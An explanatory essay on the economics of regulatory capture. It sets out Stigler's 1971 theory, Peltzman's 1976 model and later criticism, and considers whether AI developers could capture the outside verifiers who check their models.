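# Regulatory capture: Stigler's and Peltzman's theories, and whether they apply to AI verifiers that work closely with developers

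## What regulatory capture is, and what was believed before 1971

Regulatory capture is the process by which a body that exists to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry instead. Economists and political scientists have studied it mainly in government agencies, above all the American commissions that regulated railway rates and, later, electricity prices. The problem starts with the ordinary work of oversight. An inspector who wants to know whether a plant is safe has to ask the people who run it, who hold the records, decide how readily to answer and, in some industries, pay for the inspection. The overseer therefore depends on the firm's cooperation every working day, but rarely hears from the public it is supposed to protect.

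The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies (developers) build the most capable AI models, and outside bodies (verifiers) have begun to check those models and the developers' claims about their safety. Verifiers may also call themselves evaluators, auditors or assessors. Their staff may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, read internal documents, interview employees and report what they find. A regulator can legally compel a firm to hand over records, fine it, or forbid it to sell, but a verifier usually has none of these powers. It sees what the developer agrees to show, and if it is dissatisfied it can say so in public (where its contract allows) or stop working with the developer. In some cases the developer also chooses and pays the verifier, as companies have long done with their auditors. This is called the client-pays model. Capture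 theory was developed to explain bodies with legal powers, so it may not apply to verifiers that lack them.

### What counts as capture

Under the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The industry can influence the text of a law or the way officials apply it.

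Much of what newspapers call capture falls outside this definition. Every industry lobbies and sends engineers to explain why a draft standard will not work, and the engineers are sometimes right. Such influence becomes capture only when it consistently moves the rules away from what the public needs. Corruption is one possible means to capture, but a bribe to a single inspector may change one decision without changing the agency's overall direction, and an agency can come to serve an industry without anyone breaking a law. Incompetence can also benefit a firm, as when an understaffed agency misses its fraud, but Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the firm worked to bring the failure about.

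"Public interest" is the awkward term in the definition. It could be measured democratically, by what majorities repeatedly vote for, or by an economist's calculation of welfare. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between these measures. They ask only that anyone who alleges capture commit to an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal body that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older it grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves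 only that one interested observer expected capture. The letter is still relevant to AI verifiers because Olney valued the commission for calming the public, which a body can do without legal powers.

The American judge and legal scholar Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses the word more narrowly, to mean that firms have fought an agency and won. By his definition, a law that the legislature wrote from the start to shield an industry from newcomers is not capture, because the firms had no agency to defeat. Carpenter and Moss's broader definition covers both cases, and it is the better one to use here because much of the later theory concerns laws that industries themselves wanted.

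Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new agency and policy, and weak when the regulation still helps the public but less than it should. Suppose an inspectorate costs $20 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm without industry pressure. If that pressure softens inspections so that they prevent only $50 million, the public is still $30 million ahead, and the capture is weak. If inspections soften further and prevent only $10 million of harm, the public loses $10 million a year by keeping them, and the capture is strong. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, not the regulator's motives, so an agency that thinks only of the industry could still count as weakly captured if its work did enough good. In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most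 regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. They base this judgement on case studies, most of them American, and nobody has counted how often each kind occurs.

Industries also gain different things from capture. Mid-twentieth-century writers worried about rules that keep competitors out and so let existing firms collect rent, which is income above what they would earn under full competition (or, where buyers lack information about a product, under full disclosure). More recent complaints are mostly about industries getting rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A verifier cannot shut anyone out of a market, so if developers do capture verifiers, the first thing to look for is corrosive capture, such as easier tests or gentler wording in reports.

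### Regulation as a remedy for market failure

Until about 1960, most economists believed that regulation arises to correct market failures for the benefit of the public, a view called the public-interest theory. The standard example was natural monopoly, an industry such as electricity supply in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Without regulation that firm would overcharge, so the state appoints a commission to hold its prices near its costs.

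Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, traced the theory's appeal to two assumptions, that unregulated markets are fragile and apt to work badly and that government regulation costs next to nothing. Anyone who accepts both can explain every regulation as a response to a market defect. Economists also took for granted that regulation worked. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that his profession assumed electricity would have cost substantially more without regulatory commissions, which nobody had checked before 1962.

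By the time Posner wrote, the theory faced several objections. If it were right, regulation would be concentrated in industries with few firms or with large side effects on outsiders. But American governments also regulated trucking, taxis, stockbroking and airlines, where it was hard to find either feature. Some industries had even asked for regulation. The railways supported the first Interstate Commerce Act because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and the telephone company AT&T pressed for state regulation to end competition. Posner conceded that this evidence was not decisive, since other groups had backed the same laws. He thought the theory's lack of a mechanism was a more serious problem. Economists can explain how self-interested buyers and sellers arrive at an efficient price, but no one had explained how the public's sense of what would be good for everyone becomes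 law when each voter may gain more from some other policy.

Defenders could reply that agencies start with honest purposes and are then badly run, but Posner found surprisingly little evidence of bad management. Agency staff want promotion and fear humiliation much as other employees do, and agency heads must ask the legislature for money every year.

Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, shows that American reformers before 1960 already knew that private interests could corrupt public institutions, although they did not use the word "capture". They designed much of their regulation to keep corporate influence in check.

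### Doubts about the agencies

Political scientists lost confidence in the regulatory commissions before economists did. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which the agency loses its vitality, and an old age of "debility and decline". The public pressure that creates an agency fades while the industry remains, and the firms the agency was meant to control come to dominate it.

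Posner objected in 1974 that Bernstein's life cycle described a pattern without explaining it. An industry strong enough to take over an agency ought to have been strong enough to stop the legislature from creating it. The account also did not explain why customers could not capture the agency instead. Posner read the ICC's history as the reverse of Bernstein's sequence, because the original act of 1887 already served the railways and later amendments served them less. The Hepburn Act, for instance, let the commission fix maximum rates. The ICC also came to regulate truckers and barge lines, which competed with the railways, and the life cycle does not predict which of them would win.

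Posner instead attributed agencies' decline to the legislature's limited time. Bargaining among hundreds of legislators is slow and laborious, so as new problems arise, the legislature spends less time watching the agencies it set up for the old ones. An agency could decline this way without any industry trying to capture it, and the result might look just like capture from outside. In a model by Weingast (1978), producers dominate an agency once voters stop rewarding politicians on the issue, but a captured agency can recover when voters take an interest again.

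The first real measurement came from *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), by the Chicago economist George Stigler and his colleague Claire Friedland. American states had begun to regulate electricity at different dates, and about a third had not done so by 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in states with and without regulation. They took prices from the early 1920s and used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one quantity. The regression related price to demand (how urban and how rich a state was), supply (the cost of fuel and the share of cheap hydroelectric power) and whether the state regulated electricity.

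Prices in regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower than in unregulated ones, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result for output was similar. They argued that customers and capital could move elsewhere easily enough to leave even a monopolist little room to overcharge, and so little for a commission to correct. They called all the regulatory activity "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

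The figure was wrong, as Peltzman reports in Chicago Booth Review. He reran the main regressions on the original data and found two errors. Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small, and they had used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of about 2.3. The corrected estimates show regulation lowering prices by about a quarter and raising output by more than half. The statistical uncertainty did not change, so regulation may still have had no effect, but the data fit a large benefit to consumers at least as well.

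Even the paper's uncorrected result was not evidence of capture. A commission that makes no difference to prices may be captured, powerless or unnecessary, and the regression does not show which. Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, credits the paper with opening the way to the capture view, because economists then started measuring what regulation did in one industry after another, and in many of them it seemed to help the producers.

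### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of consumers

Those findings were puzzling in a democracy, where consumers have nearly all the votes. The economist Olson (1965) had already given part of the answer in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act together to advance a shared interest, even when they all agree on the goal, unless they are forced to or individually rewarded for taking part. This contradicted the common belief that people who share an interest will act together to advance it.

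For example, suppose five equal firms sell to ten million households, and a proposed rule would add $2 a year to each household's bill. The firms would collect $20 million a year in rent, or $4 million each. If lobbying for the rule costs $1 million, any one firm could pay for it alone and still finish the year $3 million ahead. The households together would lose the same $20 million. If a campaign against the rule also cost $1 million, a household that paid for it alone would spend $1 million to save $2. Ten cents from every household would cover the campaign, but each household knows that its own ten cents will not decide the outcome and that it will keep its $2 if the others pay.

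According to Olson's formula, someone will probably provide the shared benefit if F > C/V, where F is one member's share of the group's gain, C is the total cost and V is the gain to the whole group. In the example, C/V is 1/20, a firm's share is 1/5 and a household's is one ten-millionth, so only a firm meets the condition. AI developers are few, like the firms, and the people who would gain from candid reports on AI safety are as scattered as the households.

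Even small groups usually get less lobbying than would suit them best, because once the member with the most to gain has paid for as much as it wants, the others have little reason to add to it. That member also usually bears more than its share of the cost. Still, small groups do organise. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of registered American lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business, and of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups organise when they can give people another reason to join. Unions could make membership a condition of employment, and the American Medical Association helped its members fight malpractice suits, but consumers had nothing comparable.

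Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", a label that leaves out his exceptions for small groups and for special incentives. Olson also did not think business always wins. A single industry can often secure a tariff or a tax loophole, but business as a whole is a large group, and Olson observed that it had failed to stop either welfare legislation or progressive taxation. His book was about groups in general and had no theory of regulatory agencies. Stigler supplied one in 1971, in which industries are the buyers of regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, attribute the advantage of business in this theory partly to the problem Olson had described.

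## Stigler's theory of 1971: industries as buyers of regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state has the power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizens lack. It can tax people, forbid them to trade and tell firms what to charge. An industry can profit if politicians use that power on its behalf, and politicians need things that an industry can provide. Stigler's central thesis was that, "as a rule", industries acquire regulation, and that it is designed and operated mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them.

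Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, although scholars now routinely cite his 1971 paper when they discuss it. The phrase suggests that an agency starts out honest and an industry later takes it over. In Stigler's account, the industry may have wanted the agency from the beginning, so Posner's objection to Bernstein's life cycle does not apply.

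### What an industry can want from the state

Stigler listed four benefits, and the most obvious is money. By 1968 domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, whether or not they carried mail, and universities were receiving more than $3 billion a year in federal funds. But cash attracts newcomers who claim some of it. Stigler expected the leading universities to end up with a much smaller share of the federal research budget, because they had found no way to exclude other claimants.

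Control over entry avoids this problem, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1966, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year. He found trucking especially striking because large firms had no great cost advantage over small ones, so the usual argument for limiting the number of firms did not apply. A protective tariff is a weaker form of entry control because it keeps out only foreign rivals.

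An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product and encourage complements, goods that people use with it. Butter producers would like less margarine and more bread. Airlines backed federal subsidies for airports, and building unions used building codes to resist labour-saving materials.

The last benefit is price-fixing. Firms in an industry closed to newcomers can still undercut each other. A licensed trucking company can buy more trucks, and if every company does so, rates fall to the competitive level unless a regulator sets a minimum. The ban on paying interest on demand deposits (current accounts) similarly protected banks by keeping them from bidding against each other for most customers' money.

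Some industries could gain little from the state except cash subsidies. Nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants or stop people from sharing cars instead of taking the bus, and a regulator could hardly set prices for used cars, since no two are alike. Controlling entry, substitutes and prices requires coercion, so AI verifiers could not do any of these for developers unless a law gave them that power, for instance by making a verifier's approval a condition of selling a model.

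### The oil import quota

Stigler used the federal quota on oil imports to show why an industry cares about the form of a benefit as well as its size. The quota limited how much foreign oil refiners could bring into the United States, and he put its cost to the country at $5 billion or more a year. Its defenders said the country needed an adequate domestic supply in case of war.

Suppose that foreign oil costs $2 a barrel and that the import quota raises the price of domestic oil to $3. A refiner with the right to import saves $1 on every foreign barrel. A tariff of $1 a barrel would also keep the domestic price at $3 and protect domestic wells just as well, but the Treasury would collect the dollar. The refiners' interest could therefore explain why the government chose a quota and gave the import rights away, but national defence could not. Domestic oil producers would get $3 either way,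 and Stigler thought that the government would have auctioned the rights if it had considered only their interests.

Stigler also had to explain why the oil industry had not asked for cash instead, since he thought $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to it as a quota that cost consumers $5 billion. He argued that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to refining. In general, he expected an industry to prefer cash only where higher profits would draw in little extra supply.

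Posner doubted both halves of the argument. The government could have paid only the firms that existed on a certain date, and airlines had received cash subsidies for years while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out. He was writing in 1974, soon after an Arab oil embargo, and also thought it reasonable for a government to want to depend less on Arab oil. A president could impose a quota by executive order, but a tariff needed an act of Congress. Posner concluded that Stigler's comparison with a tariff proved only that the quota's purpose may have been partly public and partly private, which seems right and is a weaker conclusion than Stigler's.

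### Why politicians supply it

Stigler was sure that informed voters would reject the oil quota in a referendum. To explain how it survived, he compared political choices with market ones. In a market, a traveller who prefers the train buys a train ticket, and nobody else has to follow. People who never travel take no part in the decision, while a company that ships freight every day in effect votes many times. But if the government must choose between subsidising railways and subsidising airlines, the choice binds everyone, so everyone has to decide at the same time, and people who don't care have the same vote as those whose living depends on the result.

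Holding a separate vote on every such question would be far too expensive. Voters instead elect representatives with wide discretion and judge them rarely, on many issues at once. Few voters will study the details, because they would have to learn about many policies that hardly affect them for a tiny chance of changing any. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs called such voters "rationally ignorant", as Peltzman recounts in Chicago Booth Review. A small group with a large stake has more reason to study the details, and by Olson's argument it can also organise more easily. The political system therefore favours strong preferences, even when only a minority holds them, over weak ones that most people share.

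Stigler argued that if a representative refuses favours to ten large industries, each will work to elect someone more obliging. Voters gain only a little from each refusal, and the people who actively oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards are too few, even combined, to keep the representative in office. A representative who wants to refuse such favours therefore needs a more durable coalition than the opponents of each one.

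The seller in this market is the political party, which needs votes and resources both during and between elections. An industry can provide campaign money, lend a businessman to head a fund-raising committee, or give jobs to party workers. It must also spend money to rally its own members and persuade other industries. Stigler conjectured that legislative leaders receive much of their payment outside politics. He thought this explained why so many politicians are lawyers, since any company can hire a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician. Competition limits what a party can demand, because voters can replace a party that becomes too greedy.

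This account is weakest in explaining how an industry gets its members to pay for a campaign for regulation, a problem Olson had described. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he offered only a plausible guess that an industry with a few dominant firms would spend more.

### Limits on what an industry can get

Even an industry that succeeds in politics gains less from the state than it would as a private cartel. In a market, a firm's influence over price depends on its output, but in politics small firms have more influence than their output would give them. The original oil import quotas gave the smallest refineries import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Posner questioned whether small firms' political influence explains this, since large firms have more employees and so more votes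 behind them.

Public procedure also costs money. Stigler cited a study by Robert Gerwig which found that the expense and delay of federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state. The political process also gives outsiders influence over an industry. Broadcasters would have earned more if the government had not spread television channels among many small communities, and outsiders had a say whenever a railway wanted to close an unprofitable line.

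Obtaining a law costs a large industry more than a small one, but less in proportion to its size. Stigler therefore expected the smallest industries to get nothing unless they had a special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district.

### The test on truck weights

Trucks worked almost entirely within cities before 1925, but by 1930 they carried an estimated 4 per cent of freight between cities. The railways turned to state regulation as one way of fighting them. Their influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

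To find out whether economic interests shaped the rules elsewhere, Stigler ran a regression on the weight limits of the 48 states in 1932–33. He used three measures from 1930:

- The number of trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers stood for the farmers' interest in heavier trucks.
- The average length of a railway freight haul, in miles, stood for the railways' interest. Trucks competed mainly on short routes, so railways with long hauls had less reason to oppose them.
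- The percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface stood for the public's interest in keeping heavy trucks off weak roads.

For four-wheel trucks, with the limit in thousands of pounds, the result was:

limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × length of haul + 0.2641 × good roads

An extra 100 miles of average haul went with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For Mississippi, which had few farm trucks and poor roads, the equation gives about 18,300 pounds, and the actual limit was about 18,000. It gives 30,100 pounds for New York, where the limit was 33,600, and 27,500 for California, where it was about 22,000. All three measures were statistically significant in the direction Stigler expected, and together they accounted for half of the variation in limits among the states.

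The result for six-wheel trucks was weaker. Across 46 states, the same three measures accounted for only a quarter of the variation. Stigler described all three as significant, but in his table the estimate for road quality was only 1.15 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2.

Posner knew of only three studies that had tested Stigler's theory itself rather than the general idea that interest groups matter, and he thought only this study clearly supported it. But Carrigan and Coglianese, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, offer another explanation for the railway result. Sparsely populated states tend to have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Stigler did not include population density in the regression, so his results cannot separate the two explanations.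 A public-minded legislature might also have allowed heavier trucks where more farmers relied on them, and the road measure was already about the public's interest. The study is good evidence that the limits varied with local economic conditions, but much weaker evidence that the railways bought them.

### The test on occupational licences

Licensing blocks entry to an occupation by making it a crime to practise without a licence. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members, and so more votes, and where more of those members lived in large cities, which made them easier to organise. He tested this on eleven occupations, including barbers, dentists, lawyers and embalmers, using data from 29 to 48 states for each. He regressed the year in which a state first regulated entry on the occupation's share of the labour force and the fraction of its members in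 large cities.

This produced 22 estimates. Nine were statistically significant, two of them only by a lenient standard, and all nine had the expected sign. Together, the two measures explained about a third of the variation in licensing dates for veterinarians, the highest share for any occupation, but less than 1 per cent for embalmers. When Stigler pooled the occupations, urban concentration was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but size was not. He called the results "not robust" and suspected problems with the data. For example, he had to use 1930 figures for barbers, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910.

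Stigler also found some evidence that organised opposition could delay licensing. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later.

Stigler then compared 20 professions in 1960: ten licensed, three partly licensed and seven unlicensed. The licensed professions had average incomes of about $8,700, against $5,800 for the unlicensed, and their members less often worked for businesses, which have a reason to oppose licensing. But a licence can itself raise incomes, and Stigler assumed that the gap had existed beforehand. An occupation's size and urban concentration, the two measures in his regressions, made no difference in this comparison. He claimed only "a modicum" of additional support for the theory.

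Stigler's licensing study adds little to the case for his theory, because even its favourable results could also be explained by customer protection. Licensing may protect customers who cannot judge a practitioner's skill, and Carrigan and Coglianese note that this benefit would be largest in cities and in occupations with many members and customers, which is where Stigler expected licensing to come early. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, compared the two explanations for eleven occupations and judged that, at least in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, the evidence fitted the protection of uninformed customers better than industry capture. More recently, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues found that both public and private interests influenced the spread of licensing across the states.

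### Criticisms and replies

The words "as a rule" have drawn the most objections. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls the claim false in ProMarket's essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. Car makers strenuously opposed a 2014 rule, projected to cost more than $600 million a year, that required rear-view cameras, and many electricity companies opposed a 2015 rule on greenhouse gases. Sunstein accepts that industries sometimes get the rules they want, but he objects that Stigler never explained what "acquired" means. Nobody actually buys a regulation, so Stigler needed to identify the threat or promise that makes an official issue one.

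Carpenter replies in ProMarket that Stigler was thinking of whole systems of regulation, such as those for trucking and licensed occupations, and that counterexamples do not invalidate the strong cases. But he also thinks Stigler was largely wrong. Established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, even though those laws made it harder for new rivals to enter. Carrigan and Coglianese defend Stigler by citing his statement that large industries do not always get what they want. Their defense makes the theory more believable, but only by giving up the "rule".

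Peltzman offers a narrower version of Stigler's theory in ProMarket. He thinks the theory fails to explain why regulation begins or ends, because industries so often resist new regulation. He finds it better at explaining what happens once regulation is in place, when the industry nearly always gains a prominent role in how an agency works. Under this version, developers could oppose the creation of a verifier and later come to influence it.

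Posner had a different worry, that the theory was too "spongy" to refute. An industry with few firms can organise easily, which should help it to obtain regulation, but it can also fix prices privately and so needs regulation less. An industry with many firms finds it harder to organise but has more votes. Supporters of the theory can therefore explain favourable regulation both in farming, which has many producers, and in local telephone service, which has few. Posner had once thought the car industry, with few firms and many employees, an ideal buyer of regulation, but it had failed to prevent safety and emission rules. He also complained that researchers picked cases that seemed likely to fit the theory instead of drawing a random sample of laws.

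Stigler made the theory even harder to test when he wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter shows in ProMarket why this inference fails. A drug regulator with no favourites might have reviewed twenty products from an old company and none from a new one. Because it knows more about the old company, it can reasonably approve that company's next drug with less hesitation. The old company then gains an advantage without having influenced anyone. Carpenter reports that a model of this kind fits the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's theory does.

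Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales suggest looking at the industry's behaviour instead, using what they call a screaming test. A rule that protects consumers should hurt the industry a little, so the industry should lobby and file comments against it. If it stays silent, they infer that the rule is useless or helps the established firms. Sunstein's essay in the same collection contains a reason for caution. Companies that already provide a safety feature may welcome a rule that forces it on their competitors, and the public may gain from that rule too.

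Critics also object that Stigler treated the legislature and the agency as one actor. In Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman describes the theory's suppliers of regulation as "unspecified political actors". In Stigler's account, industries obtain regulation by providing the votes and campaign money that parties need, and both of his statistical studies concerned state laws. Agency officials do not run for election, so the account does not directly explain why they would favour an industry. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that this limits how widely some of his claims apply but does not undermine the economic approach, and that later scholars have modelled legislators and agencies separately.

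Some critics also find Stigler's view of officials too narrow. The economist Andrei Shleifer argues in ProMarket that the exchange of favours is probably the most important cause of bad regulation, but that ideology, ignorance and an agency's narrow mission also cause a good deal of it. Stigler's practical advice is compatible with this because it was about incentives. He thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, appeals to the commissioners' conscience would achieve nothing unless someone also changed the commission's political support and rewarded its members "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". This advice does not depend on legal powers, so it applies equally to a private verifier that earns its income from the developers it checks.

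## Peltzman's model of 1976: regulators who balance several groups

Regulated industries accept rules that no cartel would choose. American railways had to keep running unprofitable passenger trains and short freight services. Electricity companies had to charge customers 500 miles from the grid the same rate as customers next door to it. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives this rule as an example of something Stigler's theory could not explain.

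Peltzman (1976) offered an explanation in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. He kept Stigler's assumption that officials trade favours for political support, but his regulator collects support from several groups at once and loses some whenever a decision hurts one of them. The regulator is whoever makes the decision, whether a legislature or a commission. Peltzman assumed that competition for the office forces the regulator to gather as much support as possible. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, names the 1976 paper and a 1983 article by Gary Becker as the main developments of the theory after Stigler.

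### How many people can win

Stigler had argued informally that a favour spread over too many people is worth too little to each of them. Peltzman began by turning this into equations. A regulator takes money from some people, gives it to others, and tries to make net support, M, as large as possible:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of people the decision could affect and n is the number who gain, so N − n people lose. f is the chance that a gainer supports the regulator, and h is the chance that a loser opposes the regulator. If 200 people out of 1,000 gain, with f at 0.6 and h at 0.1, the regulator wins 120 supporters and makes 80 opponents, a net gain of 40.

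A gainer's support depends on g, the net gain per head:

g = (T − K − C)/n

- T is the total amount transferred.
- K is what the gainers spend on calming the losers, for instance through lobbying and publicity.
- C is the cost of organising the gainers, which increases with their number.

A loser's opposition rises with the tax rate, t, and falls as the gainers spend more per loser to reduce it. The "tax" can also be a regulated price above cost, which takes money from buyers in the same way. The tax has to raise the whole transfer, T, so T = t·B·(N − n), where B is each loser's taxable wealth. B shrinks as the rate rises, because people avoid what is heavily taxed.

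The regulator chooses T, K and n. At the best transfer,

f′ = h′/(B + t·B′)

where f′ is the increase in a gainer's chance of support from one more dollar, h′ is the increase in a loser's chance of opposition from a slightly higher tax rate, and B′, a negative number, is the change in the tax base as the rate rises. The expression B + t·B′ is the extra revenue that a higher rate brings in from each loser. The equation means that one more dollar for the gainers wins exactly as much support as it costs in opposition from the people who pay it.

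Since f′ and h′ are both positive, B + t·B′ must be positive too, so the regulator stops before the tax reaches the rate that would raise the most money. Suppose each loser has $100 of taxable wealth at a zero rate and $1 less for every percentage point of tax. Raising the rate from 10 to 11 per cent brings in another 79 cents per loser, but raising it from 49 to 50 per cent brings in only one cent more and still increases opposition. A regulator who cared only about the gainers would set the rate at 50 per cent, but one who also counts opponents stops below that, so the winning group gets less than the state could give it.

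Similarly, the regulator must choose K so that the last dollar spent on calming the losers reduces opposition by as much as it would have raised support if the gainers had kept it.

The number of gainers also has a limit. Admitting one more person turns a likely opponent into a likely supporter, which is worth f + h. But the newcomer takes a share of the transfer and costs something to organise, and the remaining losers then have to pay more each. Balancing these effects gives

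n/N = 1 − f′·(g + a)/[f + h + f′·(a − m)]

where a is the average cost of organising a gainer and m is the cost of organising one more. The fraction after the minus sign is positive, so the gainers are always fewer than the whole population. For example, suppose each gainer nets $100, organising costs $20 a head however many join, f is 0.6, h is 0.2 and an extra dollar raises a gainer's chance of support by 0.004. The formula then gives 1 − 0.48/0.8, so 40 per cent of people gain.

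The winning group is larger when support is easier to win. It is also larger when opposition is more effective, because the regulator then has to spare more people. When losers hardly notice what they pay, the regulator can tax the many and favour a few, as Stigler expected. But Peltzman could not confirm Stigler's claim that the cost of organising also keeps the winning group small, because a higher cost could make the group smaller or larger. It leaves less for each gainer, which is a reason to admit fewer. It also leads the group to spend less on calming the losers, and this smaller sum works best on fewer people, which is a reason to turn some losers into gainers.

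Even when people organise by economic interest, with producers on one side and consumers on the other, the regulator has a reason to split the losing side by sparing some of its members. Peltzman concluded that the winning coalition will usually include some consumers.

### Choosing a price

Peltzman then considered a regulator who controls an industry's price and the entry of new firms. Support now depends on the price, p, and on the industry's profit, π:

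M = M(p, π)

Consumers withdraw support as the price rises, and producers give more as profit rises. Peltzman assumed diminishing returns on both sides, so each extra dollar of profit wins less support than the last, and each further price rise loses more support than the last. He also assumed that consumers care about the price they pay but do not resent the industry's profit.

The regulator cannot choose price and profit separately, because demand and costs determine how much profit each price produces. On a graph, profit forms a hill. It is zero at the competitive price, which just covers costs, and climbs to a peak at the price a monopolist would charge. Beyond the peak it falls, because too many buyers leave. The regulator looks for the point on this hill with the most support, where

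M_π · π′(p) = −M_p

M_π is the support the regulator gains from one more dollar of producer profit, π′(p) is the profit added by a one-dollar increase in price, and −M_p is the support the regulator loses among consumers from that increase. At the price that maximizes the regulator's support, the support gained from producers by raising the price slightly equals the support lost among consumers.

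The right-hand side and M_π are both positive, so π′(p) is positive too. Profit is therefore still rising with price, which means the regulator sets the price below the monopoly level. At the monopoly price, a small cut would barely reduce the industry's profit but would still please consumers, so a regulator who needs both groups will always make it. The regulator would choose the monopoly price only if consumers did not react at all to a slightly higher price.

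The argument at the bottom of the hill is similar, but it also assumes that a first small increase above the competitive price wins more support from producers than it loses among consumers. That is plausible, since the industry has no profit yet and consumers are paying the lowest price that covers costs, but the signs of the terms do not guarantee it.

The condition also doesn't determine how far the regulated price is from either the competitive price or the monopoly price. Peltzman acknowledged that the difference might be trivial. He focused on how the outcome shifts when costs or demand change, rather than on how much each group gets.

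### A worked example

An invented example shows how the balance works. At price p an industry sells 100 − p units, and each unit costs $20 to make. Profit is therefore (p − 20)(100 − p). Let support be

M = π − (w/2)(p − 20)²

where w measures how strongly consumers react to a price above cost. The regulator's best price is then (120 + 20w)/(2 + w).

| Consumers' weight, w | Price | Units sold | Profit |
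|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| 2 | $40 | 60 | $1,200 |
| 8 | $28 | 72 | $576 |
| 38 | $22 | 78 | $156 |

When w is zero, the regulator gives consumers no weight and allows the monopoly price. As w grows, the price approaches the competitive level of $20 but never reaches it. When w is 2, raising the price from $40 to $41 would add about $40 of profit and lose the same amount of consumer support.

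If the unit cost falls to $10 while w stays at 2 and consumers still compare the price with $20, the price falls only to $37.50, which passes on a quarter of the saving. If consumers began comparing the price with the new cost of $10, it would fall to $32.50. An unregulated monopolist would also pass on only part of the saving, cutting the price from $60 to $55.

This version of M treats every dollar of profit as worth the same support, which leaves out the effect behind most of Peltzman's predictions. To include it, let support be 1,200·ln π − (p − 20)², where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each extra dollar of profit adds less support as profit grows. The regulator's best price is still $40, and the firm's profit is still $1,200. Now suppose the firm has to pay a charge of $544 however much it sells. A monopolist would keep the price at $60 and lose the whole $544. The regulator raises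 the price from $40 to $44, which shifts part of the loss to consumers and leaves the firm with a profit of $800 instead of the $656 it would have made at the old price.

Peltzman called this a political wealth effect. The charge leaves the regulator with less to distribute, and it loses the least political support by taking a little from each group. Similarly, if the industry becomes more profitable, the regulator lets the firm keep some of the gain and gives the rest to consumers through a lower price.

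### Which industries attract regulation

A politician gains most by regulating an industry whose price is far from the one that wins the most support. In the first version of the example, with w at 2, support is 800 at a price of $40 and zero at both the competitive price of $20 and the monopoly price of $60. Regulating either a competitive industry or a monopoly therefore gains 800. If an industry's few firms already charge $45, support is 750 without regulation, so regulating them gains only 50.

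Peltzman's model could explain why American governments regulated both apparent natural monopolies, such as railways and telephones, and industries with many competitors, such as trucking, taxis and farming. The public-interest theory could not easily explain why they regulated the competitive industries, while Stigler's had difficulty explaining the regulation of monopolies, which had little to gain from a commission. But Peltzman admitted that his model did not explain why governments left many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated.

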